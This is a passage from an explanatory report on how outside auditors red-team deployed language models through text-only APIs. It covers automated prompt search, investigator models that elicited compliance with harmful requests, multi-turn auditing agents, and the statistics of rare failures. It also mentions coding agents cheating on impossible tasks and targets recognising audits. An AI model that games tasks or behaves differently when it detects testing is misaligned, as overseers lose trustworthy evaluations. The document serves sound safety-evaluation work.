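# Text-only adversarial testing of deployed language models by external auditors

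## What can an outside auditor see through a model's API?

In text-only adversarial testing, an auditor from outside the company that runs a language model sends it prompts meant to provoke a failure, which is a reply that breaks a stated rule. The auditor sends the prompts through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' own software uses to send requests to the provider, and receives little besides text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, notes that outside access to the most advanced systems often goes no further than this and is at the developer's discretion.

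Suppose a company offers a health assistant, and an outside group wants to know whether it ever tells a user who has missed a dose of medicine to take a double dose. The group can collect up to 20,000 replies. It first has to word the rule against this advice carefully, because the instructions for some medicines, such as certain contraceptive pills, do allow two tablets in a day. It also needs a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether each reply breaks the rule.

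Judging the replies may well cost more than obtaining them. Providers charge by the token, a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If the group paid those rates, and each exchange took 300 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the whole budget would come to about $850. A person who spent half a minute on each reply would need about 167 hours to read them all.

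### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes one token at a time. From all the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply ends. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

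P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners usually add the logarithms instead, which gives the reply's log-probability. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003 and a natural log-probability of about −10.5. Two long replies to the same prompt will therefore rarely match word for word, even when they give the same advice. The auditor is interested in the prompt's failure rate, which is the combined probability of all replies that break the rule, however they are worded.

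Two common settings change the probabilities before the system draws a token. Temperature is a number that divides every token's score. Values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 spread the probability more evenly. By convention, a temperature of 0 means the system always takes the top token. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, gives all other tokens a probability of zero, and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it because the long tail of unlikely tokens was making generated text incoherent.

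These settings can determine whether a failure is possible. Suppose the health assistant has written "If you missed a dose, take" and three tokens could follow: "your" with a probability of 0.90, "it" with 0.09 and "two" with 0.01. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of "two" from one in 100 to about one in 8,000. With the temperature back at 1 and top-p at 0.95, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.99, which exceeds the cutoff, so the assistant cannot produce "two" at that point, however often the auditor asks.

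An outside auditor often cannot set temperature or top-p. Anthropic's guide tells callers of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit both. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that parameter support differs by model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the small model gpt-5-nano quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and permits only the default of 1. This restriction matters less than it might seem for an audit of a deployed product, because the public also gets the provider's settings, and a failure rate measured under other settings would not describe the system people use.

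Random sampling can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests drew more than one label. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed changing, the share was still 13 to 24 percent. Some of this variation reflects disagreement over borderline material, and a switch from refusal to partial answer is not always a failure. Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other category, while requests about self-harm hardly varied. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the large commercial systems of 2026. But those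 systems also sample their replies, so one safe reply doesn't show that a model will always handle a prompt safely. If a prompt draws a harmful reply one time in five, a single trial has an 80 percent chance of missing the failure.

Setting the temperature to 0, where an API allows it, does not fully remove the variation. Between 5 and 12 percent of Larsen's requests still changed label across seeds at temperature 0, partly because the judge made errors. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial APIs also give varying replies at this setting. The hardware is one reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that replies can change with the batch size and with the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference in an early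 token can change the reasoning that follows.

### The path of one request

The text an auditor receives comes from a whole deployed system, and the model is one part of it. The other parts can differ even between products from the same company. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 includes safety classifiers that can decline a request, while Mythos 5 does not. A single question helps show how such a system works. A user of the health assistant types, "I forgot my blood pressure tablet this morning. What should I take tonight?"

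The company's software places a system prompt before the question that the model receives. This is a standing set of instructions, which might tell the assistant to refer all dosing questions to a pharmacist. The auditor cannot see these instructions. If the assistant declines to give a dose, the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to be cautious or is following the system prompt.

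An input filter may come next. Safety filters are classifiers, separate from the main model, that can block or reroute a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a system in which a filter can block a request before the model has written anything, leaving the response empty. Some APIs flag the block in a field beside the text. A health assistant built on such an API might pass that flag on or replace it with a polite apology that looks like any other reply. When a question gets through, the auditor cannot tell how close it came to being blocked.

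In current systems, the model usually writes reasoning before its reply. OpenAI tells developers that this reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens on an easy problem to tens of thousands on a hard one. Its API returns the number of reasoning tokens and charges for them, but does not return their text. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The caller gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back on the next turn. Much of the randomness in the reply comes from this hidden reasoning. The model might misremember the strength of the tablet in one run and not in the next, and the auditor sees only that one answer was wrong. The probability of a visible reply is therefore an average over all the hidden reasoning that could have preceded it.

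An output filter can stop a reply partway through. Whether the auditor sees the unfinished text depends on how the product delivers its answers. If it streams text as the model writes it, part of a dangerous sentence may appear before the filter stops the reply. If it sends only finished replies, the partial text may never leave the provider's servers.

Finally, the system may send a flagged request to a fallback model. Anthropic offers this to developers as an option, and the fallback may be less capable, depending on the policy area. Its API responses include the name of the model that answered, but the operator of a health assistant doesn't have to show that name to the user. After a fallback, Anthropic's system also sends later requests in the same conversation to the fallback model for about an hour, so an auditor who tests long conversations could be collecting replies from a different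 model without knowing it.

The auditor receives only the paragraph of text that comes out at the end of this path. If it recommends a double dose, the deployed system has failed, whichever component was at fault. If it doesn't, the model may have given sound advice, a filter may have blocked bad advice, or a second model may have intervened.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers classify auditors by how much of this system they can access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods for each level of access. The right-hand column below compares that list with text-only access, which is what the group testing the health assistant has.

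| Level | What the evaluator can do | With text-only access |
|---|---|---|
| No access before release | Test the commercial product once it is on sale | Yes |
| Black-box | Query the model before release; sample versions from different points in training; query a "helpful-only" version without harmlessness training; read the raw reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | Queries only, and only after release |
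| Grey-box | See log-probabilities and raw token scores; see what the safety filters returned; change the sampling method; fine-tune the model on new data; observe some internal activations | No |
| White-box | View and change all internal states; compute gradients; fine-tune with a custom objective; inspect the safety filters separately from the model | No |

Text-only access is therefore narrower than "black-box" access in this scheme, and the difference matters when reading published audits. An evaluator who can turn off the filters or read the raw reasoning still counts as black-box, but can answer questions that the group with the health assistant cannot. Charnock and colleagues are also rather pessimistic about testing that begins only after release, because a product's safeguards can hide what the model is capable of and request limits can leave too few replies for firm statistics.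 The concern about safeguards matters less here, because the group wants to know what users are told, and the safeguards affect that.

The boundary between black-box and grey-box access is not always clear in practice. A flag showing that a filter blocked a request gives the auditor a little grey-box information. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, while others reject requests for them, as in the error messages developers quote in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*.

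Writers also disagree on the terms for types of access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also class sampling probabilities as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers post-incident investigations, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployment's system prompts and logs but cannot see the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Because the terms vary, an auditor does better to list what was and was not available than to rely on a label.

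### Three claims an audit might make

To show that the health assistant sometimes gives double-dose advice, the group needs only one failing reply, however it found the prompt. It needs to keep the prompt, the date and the full text, and a second check needs to confirm the judge's decision. This claim requires no statistics, but a single reply doesn't show whether the same prompt fails every other time or once in a million.

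A claim about frequency is harder to support. The group might want to claim that, across a list of 5,000 missed-dose questions, at most one reply in 1,000 recommends a double dose. It would have to fix the list in advance, draw questions from it at random, know roughly how often its judge errs, and state a confidence level for the result. The result would apply only to questions on the list, so if they were all in English, it wouldn't show how the model answers in Spanish.

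A low failure rate can still mean many failures once a product is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then produce dangerous ones over billions of requests. If the assistant recommended a double dose once in every 100,000 replies, the group would probably see no failure in its 20,000 replies, but a service that answered a million such questions would give the bad advice about ten times.

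The most ambitious claim an auditor can make is that no possible prompt will make the model fail. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. Charnock and colleagues make the general point that sampling cannot efficiently cover a space this large, and that results depend on which techniques the evaluator tries.

Taken literally, the claim may be false for a trivial reason. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without truncation or an output filter, a model has some minute chance of recommending a double dose in reply to any prompt. A sensible version is that no prompt raises the failure rate above some small threshold. That version still covers every prompt the group has not tried, which is almost all of them even after 20,000 clean replies.

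These differences affect how the group should use its limited number of queries. It could ask 20,000 different questions once each, ask 200 questions 100 times each, or keep rewording the questions that seem closest to producing a failure. Replies to questions drawn at random from the fixed list can be used to estimate the failure rate for the list, and any failure among them also proves that failures exist. Replies from a deliberate search for failures cannot be included in that estimate, because the share of failures among them depends on how skilfully the group searched.

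## How can an auditor search for failing prompts using replies alone?

An auditor with text-only access can try some prompts, have a judge score the replies, and use the scores to choose the next prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic form, in which one language model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. This method needs no access to the target's weights or gradients. Later methods mostly keep this structure and change how the next prompts are written.

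### The search loop

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a starting set of prompts.
2. Send each prompt to the deployed system *k* times and save the replies.
3. Have the judge score every reply, say from 0 (sound advice) to 10 (a clear breach of the rule), and average the scores for each prompt.
4. Keep the prompts with the highest averages.
5. Write new prompts that resemble the ones kept, and return to step 2.
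6. When the search budget runs out, send the best prompts again and measure their failure rates on the new replies alone.

The judge gives a graded score because nearly all replies from a decent product will pass. If it only marked replies "pass" or "fail", every prompt in the first round would probably tie at zero, and step 4 would have no score differences to use.

Suppose the group testing the health assistant writes 40 questions and sends each one five times, for a total of 200 replies. Most are plain questions about a forgotten daily tablet, and they average 0 because the replies are sound. One question, in which the user has already decided to "catch up", averages 2 because two of its five replies include a remark that an extra tablet is unlikely to do harm. Another, about a medicine taken once a week, averages 3 because several replies mix up daily and weekly instructions. No reply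 has broken the rule yet, but the group now has two questions to follow up.

The group now asks a language model for 20 variations on each lead, with other medicines, longer delays, or a carer asking on behalf of a parent. In the second round, one of the five replies to a carer's question about a weekly medicine recommends taking two tablets together. Once a second check confirms the failure, the group has shown that the assistant can fail, but not that this prompt fails one time in five.

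### Prompts written by people

The simplest way to do steps 1 and 5 is by hand. A pharmacist, for example, knows which medicines have confusing instructions and how patients talk about them, and can adjust the questions using only the text of the replies, without any software.

People can also write templates. Twenty medicines, ten lengths of delay, five kinds of user and five phrasings combine into 5,000 questions, which could serve as the group's fixed list for estimating a failure rate. A template covers all of its own combinations but misses every other prompt. Perez and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but users provoked Tay into posting racist and sexual messages with a kind the company had overlooked.

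People and models tend to write different kinds of test questions. Perez and colleagues compared their machine-written questions with 2,598 from paid human adversaries and found that 36 percent of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19 percent of the machine-written ones. Machine-written questions may therefore be more useful for testing how a model responds to polite users, and human-written ones for testing how it responds to hostile users.

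### Prompts written by a language model

Perez and colleagues tested four ways of having a model write the questions. They were looking for offensive replies from a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" used one copy of Gopher to write test questions for another. The researchers first gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. This produced 500,000 different questions, of which 3.7 percent (18,444) drew an offensive reply. They then put five of the 500,000 into the prompt as examples and asked for more. A question's chance of being chosen as an example was proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply was offensive. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with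 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as before.

The other two methods trained the question-writer. Fine-tuning it on the failing questions did about as well as giving it examples, but the questions were less varied. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the question-writer whenever the classifier finds a reply offensive, pushed the share of offensive replies above 40 percent. But 78 percent of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", for example by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so thousands of them exposed the same weakness. With a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, reinforcement learning produced questions about as difficult and varied as those the paid adversaries wrote.

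All four methods can run on text alone, since the training changes the auditor's model and the score comes from the auditor's classifier. The health group's difficulty is volume, because Perez and colleagues sent 25 times as many questions as the group can send, and to a chatbot that failed often. At a 3.7 percent failure rate, 20,000 replies would include about 740 failures to learn from. If the assistant fails far more rarely than that, the search has to rely on replies that come close to failing.

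A language model can also work from the scores of individual attempts. *BLOOM-WILT*, a project on finding rare misbehaviour, includes a text-only method of this kind. An auditor model writes several conversations for each scenario. Before each new attempt it sees some of its earlier ones with their scores, and it states a strategy before writing its opening message. The test measured whether a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, would encourage self-harm, across 100 scenarios. A single attempt per scenario gave an average score of 23.5 percent of the maximum. Making several independent attempts and keeping the worst-behaved one gave 51.0 percent, and learning from earlier attempts gave 66.2 percent for the same computing effort. So the feedback helped, although more than half of the total gain came simply from trying more often. (A companion method that reweights the target's own token probabilities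 reached 99.5 percent, but it cannot run on a text-only API.)

### Keeping a varied archive

A search that keeps only its highest scorers can end up with prompts that are all alike, as the "invisible" questions show. Evolutionary methods avoid this by making prompts compete only against others of the same type. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) adapts the MAP-Elites algorithm, which stores the best solution found so far in each cell of a grid. The researcher chooses the grid's axes, such as risk category and prompt style.

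The health group might use 12 classes of medicine for the rows and 10 situations for the columns, such as a user who can't remember whether they took the tablet or one who has crossed several time zones. That gives 120 cells. In each round of the method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell. A model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. For example, a question about a missed blood pressure tablet might become one about a missed antibiotic. The new prompt is then compared with the one already in the cell, and the winner is kept. A prompt that works in one setting often needs only small changes to work in another, and the method relies on this.

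*RainbowPlus* (2025) splits the original system into three language models: the target, a mutator that rewrites prompts and a judge that evaluates the replies. The method requires only text from the target. With five replies per candidate, 10,000 replies would be enough to test 2,000 candidates, or about 17 for each cell.

A prompt's score varies because replies are sampled randomly, so a mediocre prompt that draws one terrible reply can keep its cell for the rest of the search, beating better prompts that draw typical replies. The group can prevent this by collecting new replies for the cell's current prompt each time a challenger appears. That doubles the number of replies needed for each comparison, so the 10,000 replies would be enough to test only 1,000 challengers.

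### Training an investigator model

The methods described so far all start afresh for each kind of failure. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, which they call an investigator, to take a description of a reply and write a prompt likely to produce it. Training the investigator takes a lot of compute, but afterwards it can propose prompts for thousands of different behaviours.

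In the simpler version of the task, the researchers want one exact reply, y, and the investigator has to find a prompt, x, that makes it likely. They train the investigator to maximise

L = E[log P(y | x)] + β₁ H(q) − β₂ H(q, P)

where P is the target model and q the investigator. The first term is the average log-probability that the target gives to the wanted reply. H(q) is the investigator's entropy, which is high when it spreads its choices over many different prompts. H(q, P) is high when the target model would consider the prompts improbable text, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. The two β values set how much variety and fluency count against success.

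The researchers trained the investigator in three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Getting a reply from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given reply, so they sent a large collection of existing prompts to the target, saved the replies, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. For their tests on harmful requests, they used 110,163 such pairs, with prompts from real chatbot users. After this stage, the investigator wrote prompts on the right topic, but these prompts often failed to produce the desired reply.

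The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse options. The investigator wrote several prompts for the same reply, and a prompt counted as better than another if the target gave that reply a higher log-probability under it. This made the investigator more successful but its prompts less inventive. In some runs it learned mostly to ask the target to repeat the desired text.

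The third stage restores variety with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a technique from 1956 that tackles a complicated objective through a series of simpler ones. Each round trains a new investigator by DPO, using the reward

log P(y | x) − λ log q_old(x | y)

where q_old is a mixture of the investigators from previous rounds and λ equals β₁ − β₂. Subtracting the second term gives a bonus to prompts that the earlier investigators would have been unlikely to write. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a familiar prompt has a log-probability of −0.1 for the wanted reply and −20 under the old investigators. Its reward is −0.1 + 10 = 9.9. A novel prompt with values of −2 and −60 gets −2 + 30 = 28, and wins despite being less effective. The new investigator then joins the mixture, with equal weight for every round.

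Li and colleagues illustrate the aim with the phrase "over the lazy dog". One prompt elicits it by asking the model to repeat it, and another by giving the model the first half of the sentence to complete. Once the first round has settled on repetition, the penalty pushes later rounds towards continuation and other approaches. On 4,096 passages of ordinary web text, the combined investigators had more than three times the entropy of the DPO investigator (1.43 against 0.40), and their best attempts were slightly more successful.

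The paper's two main results come from tests on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. In one, the investigator had to get the model to comply with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of requests that models should refuse. In the other, it had to make the model endorse false beliefs, such as the idea that red enrages bulls, across 3,600 tasks. The investigator could try 25 candidate prompts per task.

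| Training completed | What it needs from the target | Success on harmful requests | Success on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Text | 42% | 81.7% |
| DPO | Log-probabilities | 98% | 83.7% |
| Frank-Wolfe, all rounds combined | Log-probabilities | 98% | 85.2% |

In a separate comparison with other methods, the DPO investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests, the 100 percent reported in the paper's abstract, but the judge for these requests was known to produce some false positives. The abstract's "85% hallucination rate" means that for 85 percent of the false beliefs, at least one of 25 prompts drew a reply endorsing the belief. If all the beliefs were equally easy to elicit and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7 percent per prompt would produce that figure.

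The researchers also used log-probabilities at the end, to rank the investigator's 25 candidate prompts for each task by how likely each made the target reply. A text-only auditor can instead send all 25 and judge the replies. That takes 1,250 replies for 50 tasks, but 90,000 for 3,600.

An auditor without log-probabilities can still run the supervised stage, though 110,163 pairs is more than five times the health group's whole budget. The auditor can also keep the novelty bonus, because it depends on the auditor's own investigators. The first term of the reward is unavailable, and judge scores are the obvious substitute. Li and colleagues tried training directly on judge scores with DPO, but this worked no better than supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning on a classifier's score worked for Perez and colleagues, perhaps because they would accept any offensive reply, so a single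 prompt formula could succeed every time. Li and colleagues' investigator had to elicit a different reply for each task.

The false-belief results are more relevant to the health group, which is looking for bad advice in answers to ordinary questions. On those tasks, the text-only stage came within four percentage points of the full method. Log-probabilities made a much bigger difference for requests the model had learned to refuse.

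Rare failures remain hard for any trained investigator to find, because nearly every attempt earns the same low reward. Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors worked, has since trained investigators on open-weight models with a smoother reward for rare behaviour, according to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to catalogue more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour.

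### Developing prompts on an open model

An auditor who can't get log-probabilities from the target can get them from an open-weight model instead. The auditor can download the model, run any white-box or grey-box search on it, and send only the most successful prompts to the target. The target needs to supply only text.

Li and colleagues trained an investigator against Llama-3.1 8B, then sent its prompts to other models. The prompts succeeded on 98 percent of the 50 harmful requests against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and on 16 to 28 percent against two commercial models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspected that their training prompts, which came from real users, might include attacks that people had written. When they trained on synthetic conversations instead, success against the commercial models dropped to between 0 and 8 percent. Some of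 the success on other models may therefore have come from imitating known human attacks rather than from weaknesses that the models share.

The health group could write a system prompt for an open model, run hundreds of thousands of missed-dose questions through the model without paying for API calls, and pick 200 prompts of clearly different kinds that drew the worst replies. Sending each to the real assistant five times would require 1,000 replies. Any failure among them would be direct evidence of a problem, because the deployed system produced the reply. Finding no failures would be weak evidence of safety, since the assistant may have different weaknesses from the open model.

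### Agents that hold a conversation

A model might give a user sound advice about a missed dose, then fail three messages later when the user mentions feeling dizzy and wanting to catch up. To find such failures, an auditor must read each reply before writing the next message. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this process. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it.

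Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a process that starts with a person writing a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to explore. An auditor model turns it into a plan, writes a system prompt for the target and sends an opening message. After each reply, the auditor decides what to send next, and it can invent the results of any software tools the target tries to use. When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a set of dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. The judge also rates whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and how realistic it looked, and a user should check those ratings before relying on the others.

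The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The target no longer sees the abandoned branch, but the auditor can still use what it revealed. For example, if the health assistant firmly rejects a double dose, the auditor can return to the opening and ask as a worried carer to see whether the advice changes. If the API requires the caller to send the whole conversation each time, the auditor can roll back by sending a shorter version. If an app stores the conversation itself, the auditor would have to start again, and random sampling would probably change the early replies.

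Petri works with text alone. Anthropic ran the tool's first demonstration, with 111 seeds and 14 models, over a public API. One optional feature, writing the opening words of the target's reply, requires more access. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* leaves it off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it. The current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and allows up to 30 turns per conversation. Running every seed once at full length would use about 5,100 replies, a quarter of the health group's budget. Providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

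The bigger obstacle to testing a finished product is that standard Petri writes the target's system prompt, so it examines how a model behaves in a role the auditor made up. The health assistant already has a system prompt, which the group can't see or replace. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests models inside their real product software, but the built-in versions cover only coding agents. The health group would have to adapt Petri so that the auditor sends only user messages.

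Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) divide its work into four stages. A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user in each one. A judge then scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure it. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the two tools now share software, with Bloom writing the seeds and a scoring guide and Petri running the conversations.

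Bloom's percentage is measured on scenarios that a model invented, so it doesn't estimate how often real users encounter the behaviour. It can also change substantially depending on which model plays the user, as Gupta and colleagues found when they tried four models on the same scenarios.

Petri is sensitive in a similar way. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditor models different background material and measured how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks. With one pair of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the abstract of a paper about this kind of cheating. With another pair, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor could draw on a real codebase. They found no consistent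 effect on two other behaviours. The target models didn't change between conditions, so these differences came from the scenarios the auditors built. An auditor should therefore try several set-ups in a small pilot, pick one, and keep it fixed while measuring.

The target may also notice that it is being tested. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) introduces a score for how hard it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the score from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, which still left most audits recognisable. The health group has an advantage because the assistant runs with its real system prompt, so only the user's messages have to look genuine.

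Sending many varied prompts is sometimes a better use of an audit than more elaborate conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for uncovering hidden behaviours, and its investigating agent did best when a helper model generated many varied prompts at once. Some of the tools needed more than ordinary chat access, such as control over the start of the target's reply.

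### More prompts or more replies per prompt?

Every method has to divide its budget between trying new prompts and repeating old ones. To estimate an average failure rate, new prompts are the better purchase. Suppose the group draws n prompts at random from a very large pool and collects k replies to each. If p is the failure rate of an individual prompt, the variance of the estimated average is

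Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk)

The second term depends only on the total number of replies, nk. The first term reflects differences between prompts, and only more prompts can reduce it, so for a fixed total, the variance is smallest with one reply per prompt.

If 1 percent of missed-dose questions fail 30 percent of the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is 0.3 percent. Asking 20,000 questions once each would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, while asking 200 questions 100 times each would give a standard error of about 0.21 points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

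Asking many different questions also finds more failures than repeating a few. Asking the 20,000 questions once each would turn up about 60 failing prompts. A set of 200 questions would contain two failing prompts on average, and about 13 percent of such sets would contain none, so repeating the questions in those sets could not reveal a failure. But a search that builds on its best prompts needs some repetition, or it will spend later rounds developing prompts that did well only by chance.

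Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each and found that those with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, while those in the middle varied a great deal. This is partly arithmetic, since an average can be near the end of a scale only if most of the scores are. Still, it suggests stopping early on prompts whose first few replies are all faultless and repeating those with mixed results more times.

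One reasonable plan is for the health group to use 5,000 replies on questions drawn at random from its fixed list, one reply each, and estimate the average failure rate from these alone. It could then start a search from the questions that produced the worst replies, using 10,000 more replies to try 2,000 prompts five times each. The last 5,000 replies would go to retesting the 25 most promising prompts 200 times each. If failures turn out to be common, the group can shorten the search. It should reserve the replies for retesting before it starts, because it could always use more replies to extend the search.

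### Retesting on fresh replies

The prompts at the top of a ranking are there partly by luck. Suppose all 2,000 prompts in the search fail 2 percent of the time. The chance that a given prompt fails at least twice in five replies is about 0.4 percent, so about eight prompts will. The group would see eight prompts that seem to fail at least 40 percent of the time, and could easily invent an explanation for what they have in common. If the group then collected 200 fresh replies to each, these prompts would average about four failures, while a prompt that really failed 40 percent of the time would produce about 80.

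Statisticians call it circular analysis when researchers use the same data to select a result and to measure it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) includes explicit safeguards against it as one of three improvements in its method for measuring unsanctioned behaviour. In *BLOOM-WILT*, the average score for the same target rose from 23.5 to 51.0 percent when the program kept the worst of several conversations, which suggests how large the effect can be. Keeping the worst conversations is a sensible way to collect examples of bad behaviour, but the higher score doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs.

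To retest properly, the group has to settle the prompt's wording, the judge and the scoring rule before collecting new replies, then calculate the failure rate from those replies alone. It should also publish how many prompts it tried. The new estimate is fair for any one prompt, but using the highest of the 25 retested rates as the headline would bring back a little of the original problem. Retesting also doesn't correct a judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly counts a reply as a failure will probably do so again.

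Conversations are harder to repeat than single prompts because each of the auditor's messages responds to the target's previous replies. The auditing group could resend the same user messages in the same order, but by the third turn they may no longer fit the target's new replies. Or it could have the auditor model hold a new conversation from the same seed. The failure rate would then depend on both the scenario and the auditor model, so another auditor model might get a different rate.

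## How rare a failure can a given number of replies find or rule out?

Suppose the health group draws 20,000 missed-dose questions at random from a very large pool, asks each one once, and finds no reply that recommends a double dose. This result limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, though the rate may not be zero. The limit comes from a short calculation that assumes the replies are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, but real audits often break both assumptions.

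### What a clean run rules out

If each reply fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent replies all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the number of failures the auditor should expect to see.

| True failure rate | Failures expected in 20,000 replies | Chance of seeing at least one | Replies needed for a 95% chance | Failures in a million uses |
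|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | over 99.99% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

The group would probably catch a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies and would almost certainly miss one that happens once in a million. Generating three million replies would cost about $127,000 at the token prices assumed earlier, not including the cost of judging them.

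The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run. The group looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 20,000 clean replies the bound is 0.015 percent. If the assistant answers a million missed-dose questions a day, that still allows 150 failures a day.

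The more familiar "plus or minus" interval doesn't work here because its width depends on the observed failure rate. With no failures, the width is zero, which would suggest that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and for rare failures they remain unreliable at much larger sample sizes. If the group sees a failure, it can use the exact binomial bound, which is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. One failure in 20,000 replies would put the upper bound at 0.024 percent.

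The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over many audits. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, which would also depend on what the group believed beforehand. Kaur handles prior beliefs by comparing two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. Each clean reply multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). After 20,000 clean replies, the odds that the rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 have fallen by a factor of about 22,000, which practically settles the question. For one in 10,000 against one in 20,000 the factor is only 2.7. For one in 100,000 against one in 200,000 it is 1.1, so the clean replies barely help to distinguish those two rates.

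The plan in the previous section would give the group a weaker bound than 0.015 percent, because only 5,000 of its replies answer questions drawn at random. If none of those replies is a failure, the bound is 0.06 percent, or 600 failures in a million uses.

### Many replies to a few prompts

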